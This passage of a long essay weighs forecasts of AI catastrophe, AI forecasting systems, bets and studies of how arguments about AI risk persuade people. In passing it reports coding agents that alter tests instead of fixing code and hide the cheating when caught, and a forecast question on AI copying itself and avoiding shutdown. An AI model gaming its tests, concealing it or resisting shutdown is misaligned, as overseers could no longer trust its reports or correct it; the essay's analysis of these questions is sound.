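A catastrophe again means the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, as in the tournament's catastrophe question. The panel's 10% forecast is for that event, while the tournament experts' 3% was for extinction, so the difference doesn't show that experts had become three times as worried. Like the tournament's definitions, the panel's definition leaves out a takeover that kills few people.

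On the matching question, the expert figure for 2100 was 12% in 2022 and is 5% now. The difference probably reflects who was asked rather than experts becoming less worried. The current panel draws on economists, computer scientists, people in industry and policy specialists, while the 2022 tournament's AI experts came disproportionately from circles already worried about AI.

The institute's summary gives no superforecaster medians for the slow and rapid scenarios, but the 0.88% that Robins used is their 2026 median for a catastrophe of this size by 2050. In the tournament, their figure for the same date was 0.73%. The two groups of superforecasters differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough. But after four years in which AI repeatedly progressed faster than they forecast, and after revising their view of its importance more than the experts did, superforecasters appear scarcely more afraid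 of it. They do think a smaller disaster is likely, with a median chance of 70% that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

A sceptic may see this as steadiness, since most of the superforecasters' estimates never depended mainly on how capable AI became. To a risk advocate, the superforecasters may seem to keep correcting the same error after the fact without asking what else it affects. The experts' answers partly support the risk advocate. If rapid progress makes catastrophe five times as likely as slow progress does, evidence of rapid progress should raise the estimate, and the superforecasters have now seen a good deal of that evidence.

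### AI forecasters

In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead at that point. Cowen seems to have been right, since in July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill.

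"Indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, and the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that those people mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though teamwork and updating are much of what makes superforecasters good. It also suspects the models of copying prices from prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. Some of the questions come from these markets, and an earlier model's answers had matched the prices it was given almost exactly. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price they were given. But those forecasters include the superforecasters' median, so the finding is no reason to prefer the humans.

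Live contests show more clearly how quickly AI systems have gained on human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* collects comparisons from the forecasting site Metaculus up to May 2026, and professional forecasters did better than AI systems in all of them. By 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the site's summer tournament, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says language models are now close to the best human forecasters, a year after writing that they couldn't compete. He works with a company that builds such systems, but the tournament's rankings are public.

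The Forecasting Research Institute's new dashboard shows catastrophe forecasts from four leading AI models, along with their median. In September 2026 the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, by the usual 10% definition, was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, according to *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The last two figures are between two and three times the human experts'.

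That result is striking, but it doesn't settle the question. The models' reputation, like the superforecasters', rests on questions that resolve within months, and the tournament found no link between accuracy on such questions and views about the end of the century. The models were also trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including the dispute about AI risk, so their forecasts may repeat one side of it. Their estimates also differ. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

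Much of the dispute is over conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments slow AI down. About a year ago the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that people working on the problem think the systems are still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, and that a proper test is some months away.

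A good conditional forecast can still mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose governments are most likely to halt AI development after a frightening accident. Catastrophe may then be more likely in futures with a halt than in those without one, even if every halt makes the world safer, because a halt is a sign that things had already gone badly. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to find out whether AI can tell causes from signs. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do in the real world.

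AI systems also share the human forecasters' weakness at predicting AI. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

### Putting money on it

Both sides of a bet have to agree on an event, a date and the stakes. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic, bet Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world before 2030. A risk advocate who wins such a bet can't collect, so Caplan paid his $100 at the start. If the world is still here on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

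Ignoring interest, the bet is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 above 50%. But it is also a loan. Doubling $100 in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and someone with no fear of AI might borrow at that rate if he needed the money. The stakes are also too small to show how confident either man is. If Caplan wins, that will be evidence against anyone who expected the end by 2030, but hardly any against someone who fears it will come in 2045.

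Disputes about capability are easier to settle. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the coming breakthroughs in mathematics, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". If they had bet on it, Marcus would have lost. But he could have lost without changing his mind about extinction, because his doubts about extinction concern how a machine would kill everyone.

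The adversarial collaboration suggests a better subject for a bet. Its concerned participants gave a 25% chance that evaluators would find, by 2030, that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down, and its sceptics gave 1%. If a risk advocate and a sceptic with these estimates agreed that the advocate would pay $10 if this didn't happen and receive $90 if it did, the advocate would expect to gain $15 on average and the sceptic would expect to gain $9. Both should be glad to take the bet, and they would probably be alive to settle it within a few years.

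## What studies of persuasion have measured

People who bet can lose money if they judge badly, but most people who hear the arguments about AI have nothing at stake. Researchers have polled such people before and after a talk, a debate, an interview or a few pages of reading. The polls measure how persuasive an argument is, but we can learn something from them about whether it is a good argument only by making a careful comparison.

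### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to about 180 people at the Harvard Science Center. He spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed the argument for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand, including that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Soares then took questions.

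*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous poll of the audience. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. That assumption rules out most government intervention, so people's answers should be higher than their ordinary p(doom).

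Attendees chose from seven ranges, and 89 of them answered both before and after the event. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The mean is a better measure of the change, because the median rose 20 points only by crossing from one range into the next.

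People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

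The total includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before and moved up. The experts' fall came from two people. If experts who change their minds are as likely to move up as down, there is a one in four chance that both would move down.

Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. It compares the hypothesis that people who changed their answer had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, the proportion observed, with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to move up or down. So the rise was almost certainly not luck. But this isn't a likelihood ratio for AI risk, and it would be just as large if the audience had moved for reasons unrelated to the arguments, such as Soares's manner of speaking.

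The audience was also unusual. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), the event listing, included the line that the race to build superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction". The people who came were already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Another 40 people answered only the first poll, and some may have left because they were unimpressed. If all 40 had kept their original answers, the mean rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

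### Whether the audience learned something

People also became more confident in their estimates, with mean confidence rising from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Those whose estimates of the risk rose tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that people were really revising their views, since someone who was confused or pressured might feel less sure.

That reading is weak, because a person can become more confident by learning something or by listening for an hour to a fluent speaker among people who seem to agree with him. If learning and social pressure are about equally likely to raise confidence, a rise in confidence doesn't favour either explanation. The two changes were also only weakly correlated, at 0.29, so one accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other.

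People who had known only a little about the subject gained the most confidence, 0.8 of a point. They may have been filling real gaps in their knowledge. But learning that Hinton and LeCun disagree about the danger could reasonably make someone less sure of any number, and only seven of the 89 reported less confidence afterwards.

The pattern in the table doesn't settle the matter either. Good arguments should move newcomers more than people who have already taken them into account, who should hardly move at all. But newcomers are also the least able to spot a bad argument. Alexander was in that position when Velikovsky's ancient history convinced him. The poll also asked about familiarity only after the event, so the talk may have influenced how much people thought they had known before.

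The audience heard a mixture of evidence and storytelling. According to *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, Soares began by asking listeners to imagine mad scientists who breed highly intelligent razor crabs and want to put them in charge of factories and weapons. He described coding agents that alter a test instead of fixing the program, apologise when caught, and sometimes do it again but hide it better. He also imagined an AI that runs a social network, fills it with fake users because they are easier to please, and eats the Sun to power more of them. The coding agents are evidence about how present training goes wrong, while the crabs and the Sun are illustrations. Nobody can tell from the poll which of these moved people.

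Soares also had a stake in the result, since he was the speaker and had co-written both the book and the study. He and Kestin acknowledge most of the study's limits, including that listeners may have felt pressure to report a higher risk, which anonymity reduces but can't remove, and that one event with one speaker may not be typical.

### Separating learning from pressure

A better experiment would recruit people without telling them the subject and assign them at random to different talks. Some would hear Soares. Others would hear an equally polished talk by a sceptic, a version of Soares's talk that kept the stories but left out the reasons, or a lecture on something unrelated. Someone with no connection to any speaker would ask participants for their estimates in private, straight afterwards and again a month later. If the reasons are what persuade people, the version without them should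 change estimates much less than the full talk.

The delay matters because people's tendency to fall in line with others usually faded within about three days in earlier work cited by *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested whether an AI system could shift the beliefs of about a thousand people but, like the Harvard poll, did not measure them again later. The researchers say that ratings collected straight after the conversation can't distinguish a lasting change of mind from passing compliance. The chatbot study did find lasting changes in moral values after brief conversations, but a lasting change need not come from good reasoning, since a person can hold on to a bad argument for years.

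In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system talked with people who believed in a conspiracy theory, under several sets of instructions. The system was much less persuasive when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. When it offered relevant facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade, belief in the conspiracy fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the ordinary version. Neither telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them nor halving the length of its replies made a detectable difference.

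That is good evidence that information accounted for most of the persuasion in those conversations. It doesn't show that the audience at Harvard changed their views for the same reason, or that information always moves people towards the truth. A speaker can mislead people with accurate facts by leaving out inconvenient ones, so an experiment on AI risk would need to test a sceptic's facts as well as an advocate's.

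To be persuaded, people also have to be willing to listen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which covert persuasion by a chatbot barely changed people's politics. The researchers argue that survey experiments probably make AI persuasion look more dangerous than it is, because outside them a chatbot can't make anyone sit through an argument. The people at Harvard had chosen to sit through one, which most people will never do.

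### With an opponent on the stage

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, polled an audience before and after a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% to 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for the sceptics, because the series awards victory to the side that gains support.

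The win is very weak evidence that the winning side was more persuasive, because the motion started with twice as many supporters and so had twice as many to lose. If the debate had persuaded both sides equally, with one person in ten on each side switching, the motion would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3. That would have left it at 63.6%, almost exactly the published result.

The organisers' own notice (Munk Debates, 2023) is misleading in a different way, because it gives 3% as the share of the audience who changed their opinions, when 3% is the net change. If 15% had switched one way and 12% the other, the net change would have been the same, but more than a quarter of the audience would have changed sides. Before the debate, 92% had said they were willing to change their minds, but the totals don't show how many did.

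The voting system also failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked for final votes by email, and it isn't known how many people replied. Voters didn't give probabilities either, so someone who thinks a 2% chance of extinction is a threat could vote the same way as Yampolskiy.

Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, tries to explain the result from the risk advocates' side and admits his bias. He thinks the sceptics' arguments were much weaker but familiar, such as the point that people have always feared new technology. He also suggests that Mitchell made LeCun look moderate, because she dismissed superintelligence as science fiction while he accepted that it was possible and said people would keep it under control. If von Wendt is right, LeCun gained support from the contrast with Mitchell, which has nothing to do with whether he was correct.

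One reader replied that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but that he had moved towards Bengio anyway, mostly because he already knew and agreed with LeCun and Mitchell's points. This is sensible, since arguments he had already taken into account gave him no reason to move. It also shows why an audience vote is a poor way to judge a debate, because the organisers, by counting changes of mind, would have credited him to the side he thought had argued worse.

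### Researchers, one at a time

Some of the longest individual conversations took place in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers. Nearly all were chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes conversations of 40 to 60 minutes in which Gates presented arguments for concern and then discussed the researchers' reactions.

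The researchers disagreed about whether the arguments worked. Those who rejected them often said that ordinary development would solve alignment problems, that people would test systems before using them, or that nobody would design a system's objective so badly. Others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Most of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

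Shermohammed and Gates (2023) found in *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* that, five or six months after the interview, 51% said it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The Harvard study had no such follow-up, and 95% of the researchers answered when Gates contacted them again. But the researchers judged the effect themselves, and the person asking had tried to interest them in the subject. A "lasting effect" could also include becoming surer that the arguments fail.

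Gates asked 58 interviewees whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 (41%) said they had. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed. If none of the 39 interviewees who weren't asked had changed their minds, the proportion would fall to 25%.

Some of the changes of mind were about timelines. Thirty researchers said at some point that general AI would never happen, and nine of them also gave an estimate of when it might. Four of the nine put it more than 200 years away, so dropping "never" didn't bring them close to the risk advocates' views. Shermohammed and Gates had the impression that people who hadn't thought about the question before were the most likely to revise their estimates. This matches the pattern at Harvard, and it may help explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's long debates, among people who knew the arguments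 well, changed so few minds.

### What randomised messages do

Random assignment removes the bias that arises when people choose whether to attend. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some people read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

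The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But this result was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear in a later, larger experiment. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about extinction.

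This counts against the Distraction Argument as a claim about readers. It is weaker evidence against the version that worries Marcus, in which talk of extinction makes AI companies richer and more powerful. Hoes and Gilardi measured only what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines, and a voter can worry about two problems at once more easily than a parliament can legislate on both.

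Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people believe about it. They wrote two versions of the same articles. In one they wrote that nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody understood the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views. A single reading therefore seems to have little effect, though Olson's complaint about the language used for the Hugging Face incident may still be right about years of exposure.

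Another 97 people in the same study read articles warning of catastrophe, and afterwards had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the argument for catastrophe. People can evidently become more pessimistic about AI in general without accepting an article's particular claim. Field also gave AI experts articles on safety, and found a drift towards concern that was too small to count as an effect.

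Hearing counterarguments can change how people respond to arguments for AI risk. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace describes an informal survey in which each person saw one of eleven arguments, including a control, and gave a p(doom) before and after. When the arguments came with counterarguments, people lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose, but only by 1.3% on average. The answer format (text box, slider or buttons) also affected people's starting estimates and how far they moved, which suggests that many had no settled number to begin with.

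One reader of the AI Impacts results suspected that any counterargument lowers people's estimates, however good it is, so the results may not show that the counterarguments were better than the arguments. The reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply. If the reply pushed estimates back up, people would be siding with whichever side they heard last.

### Messages built to win

Campaigners also test messages, but to find out what works. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. According to the summary in the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups, and the finding is useful to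 them. It isn't evidence that extinction is unlikely, since a distant or unfamiliar danger can be real and still mobilise few people.

In the summer of 2026 the consultancy Engagious played scripts about AI risk to small groups of American conservatives and liberals. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. The August script replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the change had a sizable effect, and that many listeners, most of whom had never heard of the incident, were horrified.

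It may well be reasonable to give an actual attack more weight than a chief executive's warning. But Engagious changed other parts of the script between the two rounds and had no control group, so the story may not account for the whole effect. The consultants also tested an opposing script, which promised enormous gains in health, food production and the economy, and listeners didn't believe much of it. This was hardly a fair test of the sceptics' case, because Engagious itself says the script was full of weak arguments, and sceptics such as Pinker and Marcus make quite different points.

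In the July round, people supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A campaign for those rules may therefore succeed without convincing people that AI could cause extinction, so its success would not show that they had been convinced.

### Comparing good arguments with bad ones

Convincing a reader or an audience is evidence for an argument only if bad arguments convince people less often. So a six-point rise after a talk is little evidence for the talk's argument until we know how far a worse argument, delivered with the same skill, would have moved the same people.

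Grace's survey came closest to testing this. She and her co-author, Nathan Young, had written up the arguments themselves, and they wanted to know whether the ones they found least compelling would also fail to convince the public. This is the right kind of comparison, but it relies on their own ranking of the arguments, and a sceptic might rank them differently.

A test could avoid that problem by using a flaw that both camps recognise. Cegłowski's six premises would work, because they don't show that a machine's goals would conflict with ours. Researchers could give half of a random sample those six premises and the other half the same six plus a well-supported premise about misalignment. Carlsmith and Pinker could agree beforehand that the shorter version doesn't establish its conclusion, even though they disagree about the longer one. If both versions frightened readers equally, readers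 were not noticing whether the argument was missing a premise.

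## People who came to take the risk seriously

A before-and-after poll measures how many people changed their minds, but it rarely shows which step of the argument persuaded them. Essays and interviews in which people explain why they changed their minds are more useful for that. Whether such a change is reasonable depends mostly on what the person doubted beforehand.

### The rebuttal that never came

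In 2007 Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and met people who were worried about AI. In 2012 he posted a long critique on the forum Less Wrong, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called. Karnofsky called the institute's argument "both wrong and poorly argued". He thought it ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, but it doesn't drive the car, and it has no goal it could serve by tricking anyone. Nearly all software worked this way, so he expected advanced AI to do the same.

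He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute built a vastly intelligent agent, even if it gave the agent goals that seemed harmless and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the reasoning. So he already accepted much of the case that an agent would be dangerous if somebody built one.

Karnofsky also doubted the institute's views because hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them. He assumed that computer scientists had a strong rebuttal but hadn't bothered to publish it. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote in 2016, describes how he lost that belief. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't seem to have definite reasons to dismiss it. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence*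 in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that the problem was real. Many of the book's points seemed to be new to people in the field, and none of the critics Karnofsky read used his distinction between tools and agents. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

Learning that the experts have no rebuttal only removes a reason for doubt. Suppose the arguments alone would lead a woman to put the chance of AI catastrophe at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She divides those odds by five because the experts seem unimpressed, which lowers her estimate to a little under 5%. If she then finds out that the experts never examined the arguments, she should return to 20% and stay there unless she also learns something about AI itself.

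Karnofsky had learned that the AI methods then advancing fastest seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and a system's reasoning very hard to inspect. He had always thought agents were dangerous, so this was a good reason to raise his estimate of the risk.

Another of his reasons, his growing respect for the effective altruism community, is harder to assess. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) lists it beside his change of view on AI, and he says elsewhere that the changes partly drove each other. If he trusted the community more because it had been right about AI, he could not count its opinion as further evidence about AI.

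He denies that his old view was a blunder. He says he understood the arguments he was rejecting, and that he changed his mind because of new observations, not because he found a logical error. He adds that someone who still held his earlier view would not necessarily be unreasonable.

### Surprise at what AI can do

In 2023, Hinton "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). He had once thought this could take up to 50 years, but his new, tentative estimate was 5 to 20, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

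Geoffrey Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports why he stopped believing this. Models such as GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a human brain, yet he reckoned they knew a thousand times as much as a person. And when one copy of a model learns something, every other copy can have it at once, whereas teaching another person quantum mechanics is long and painful. Hinton had doubted that machines would soon surpass people, so seeing one do much better than he expected was a good reason to change his mind. His fear that such a machine would try to gain control rests on the separate argument about subgoals, which GPT-4's fluency does little to support.

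Four years earlier, Bengio had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood its case about misalignment but still thought AI research was good for the world, because he expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries.

When ChatGPT came out, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. He had spent over two years on a method that he hoped would give neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked, so he could see how the remaining gap with human intelligence might close. By August 2023 he expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also adopted Hinton's argument that computers can share what they learn far faster than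 people can. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, many orders of magnitude less than computers can exchange, so he expected that a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically become superhuman.

Bengio changed his mind partly because of what he read about AI safety, and not only because of ChatGPT. He concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable", which had been just as true in 2019. He had felt no need to look into the problem while he thought human-level AI was far off, and began to study it when he came to expect it sooner.

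In November 2026, Patel changed his mind about timelines and recursive self-improvement. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, and expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Progress in mathematics influenced him most, as models went from failing at sums with four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

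The philosopher Toby Ord had cautioned that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI research hardly needs these abilities. Mathematicians want understanding, and settling a long list of conjectures gives them only a small part of it, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did.

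This is a good argument for faster progress, but ideas in AI research are harder to test than proofs in mathematics. A computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a training recipe can take thousands of hours on expensive chips, as it did in Epoch AI's experiment. Patel's claim is also narrower than it may sound, since he says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models still lack basic abilities to learn, and that it is naive to think GPT-6 could automate all office work. An earlier date for superintelligence also gives no information about what it would do.

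Sarah Constantin, who writes about science and technology, greatly raised her estimate of what AI will be able to do without reaching a view on catastrophe. Her April 2023 essay *Why I Am Not an AI Doomer* rested mostly on her doubt that current methods would ever produce the special ingredient in human intelligence. By the middle of 2024 she no longer held that view. In *Rethinking AI*, she says the industry will probably create minds as fully intelligent as ours sooner or later.

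She changed her mind more because of money than because of any model's performance. She had thought nobody would pay to develop AI-trained robots, and that researchers who strayed from the usual methods would ruin their careers. Then one robotics company raised $675 million, another reportedly raised close to $300 million, and the man who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning co-founded a company to build AGI. She decided she had underestimated what people will attempt when there is enough money in it.

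Constantin still doubted that any current model had the kind of agency that would make it protect itself and gather resources, and that AI could master the physical world without experimenting on it. She said she didn't know what would happen once AGI existed and would have to read more. She has given up her objection to the first premise of the argument for catastrophe but left most of the other premises open, so it would be wrong to count her as a convert.

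### When better AI should make people more worried

People often talk as if each impressive new model should raise everyone's p(doom). That holds only for those who had doubted that AI would become so capable. If a catastrophe requires very capable AI, and the only news is that such AI is certain to arrive, there is a limit to how far an estimate can rise:

highest new estimate = old estimate ÷ chance previously given to such AI

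If someone had given very capable AI only a 5% chance, becoming certain of it could raise her estimate of the risk of catastrophe twentyfold. But the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate had already given a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, so certainty would raise that sceptic's estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Such a sceptic doubts that AI would have dangerous goals or could defeat everyone, and an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis has almost no bearing on either.

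News about capability can affect the other premises indirectly. If AI arrives sooner, there is less time for safety research, which is part of what alarmed Bengio. Some abilities, such as hacking, are also dangerous in themselves. But others are reassuring. A chatbot that can explain why cruelty is wrong has at least learned what people mean by cruelty, and some early writers on AI feared that this would be the hard part to teach a machine.

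Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian, was first surprised by AI's abilities and then alarmed about nearly everything. For years he had agreed with critics who called AI a con, and he thought young researchers working on rogue AI were wasting their talent. Bregman (2026) explains in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that he went back and compared forecasts. The engineer Dan Luu had checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and found all but one of them wrong. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had foreseen in 2021 that AI agents would be browsing the web by 2026 and that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots.

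Bregman was right to stop relying on Zitron. If Bregman had dismissed the danger because he thought the technology was fake, he also had to reconsider the danger. But he compared one of the least accurate sceptics with one of the most accurate risk advocates. Zitron's mistakes about the AI business don't count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who never called AI a hoax. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who were more accurate about the near future didn't tend to give higher or lower estimates of the risk. The records Bregman cites are therefore a good reason to expect very capable AI soon, but a much weaker reason to panic.

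### New dangers, and old ones that came true

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, argued in 2023 that language models would not destroy humanity. He reasoned that they could only talk, so they could kill us only by persuading us to destroy ourselves or teaching us how. Early in 2026 he published a gloomy essay about AI disempowering people, and readers asked what had changed his mind. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith first says that he "was in a worse mood" because his rabbit had been ill. He had always expected something to replace humanity eventually, but he usually wrote about it more cheerfully.

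Readers would reasonably have taken Smith's gloomy essay for a reversal if he hadn't mentioned the rabbit. But he adds that, apart from his mood, he really had become more worried about AI killing people. He had overlooked that computer code is also a language, and that it is easier for a machine to learn because the machine can check whether the code works. This matters because AI that writes and runs software can do much more than talk.

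One of his new fears is starvation. Tractors, harvesters and food factories all run on software, and if AI writes that software and people forget how, nobody may be able to repair it when it fails or turns against them. He noticed that E. M. Forster told much the same story in *The Machine Stops* (1909). He is somewhat reassured that so many companies make AI, because people could probably use one system to fix the damage done by another.

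Bioterrorism frightens Smith more. He imagines a person who wants to end humanity using AI to design viruses and to break into automated laboratories that could make them. He cites a test of practical laboratory problem-solving in which OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own areas. The test shows that AI can give expert advice, which is worrying in itself, but the plot would also need viruses that worked as designed. Constantin still doesn't expect anyone to get biology right without experiments. Smith asked GPT-5.2 about this, and it answered that AI did not yet replace experimental testing and that the chance of a catastrophic outbreak from one compromised laboratory was low but not negligible.

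Smith did make a mistake in 2023, and correcting it was a good reason to worry more. But his change of mind gives little support to the argument about misalignment, because the villain in his main scenario is a human. He still thinks that an AI able to control the physical world would see that peaceful coexistence serves it better than genocide. His fear doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion either. By November, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) had grown increasingly sceptical that such an explosion was the right thing to argue about.

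In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026), a programmer and blogger, describes subject by subject how his views changed. He had been an optimist partly because he grew up in what he saw as an age of stagnation, and AI was the first technology that made the future he had read about as a teenager seem close.

He starts with economics. Machines have taken over nearly all the work that people did in 1790, and people are richer for it, so he had assumed there would always be something left for him to do. He now fears that AI could do the new jobs as well, and he worries most about the political result. Factory workers and lorry drivers can bring a country to a halt by refusing to work, but a state that needs nobody's labour has less reason to listen to people or keep paying them an income.

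Borretti had hoped that alignment would be an ordinary engineering problem. Early chatbots understood human morality well, and their failures were small. He says that since about 2024 developers have improved their models mainly through reinforcement learning, which has made the models more capable, harder to understand and more often misaligned. He changed his mind about whether training produces goals that nobody intended, and serious incidents are the right kind of evidence for such a change. But he goes too far when he says that these systems behave "exactly like Yudkowsky says". Yudkowsky predicts lasting alien goals, while most of the misbehaviour so far has been cheating to get a better score.

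Finally, he used to assume that people would want to stay in charge. Now he thinks they will hand power to AI, at first because those who do so outcompete those who don't, and later because they come to believe that AI would do the job better. He points to many small pieces of evidence, such as blog posts and newspaper articles written by AI, programmers who talk only about prompts, and people who settle arguments by posting ChatGPT's answer.

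The competitive pressure he describes is plausible. The grains of evidence are weaker than they look, because most of them reflect one habit, using AI to save effort. If ten independent observations each multiplied the odds of a handover of power by 1.2, together they would multiply those odds by about 6. If all ten come from the same habit, the combined factor may be little more than 1.2. People who use a chatbot to write their blog posts may also still refuse to let it command an army.

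### Believing it and feeling it

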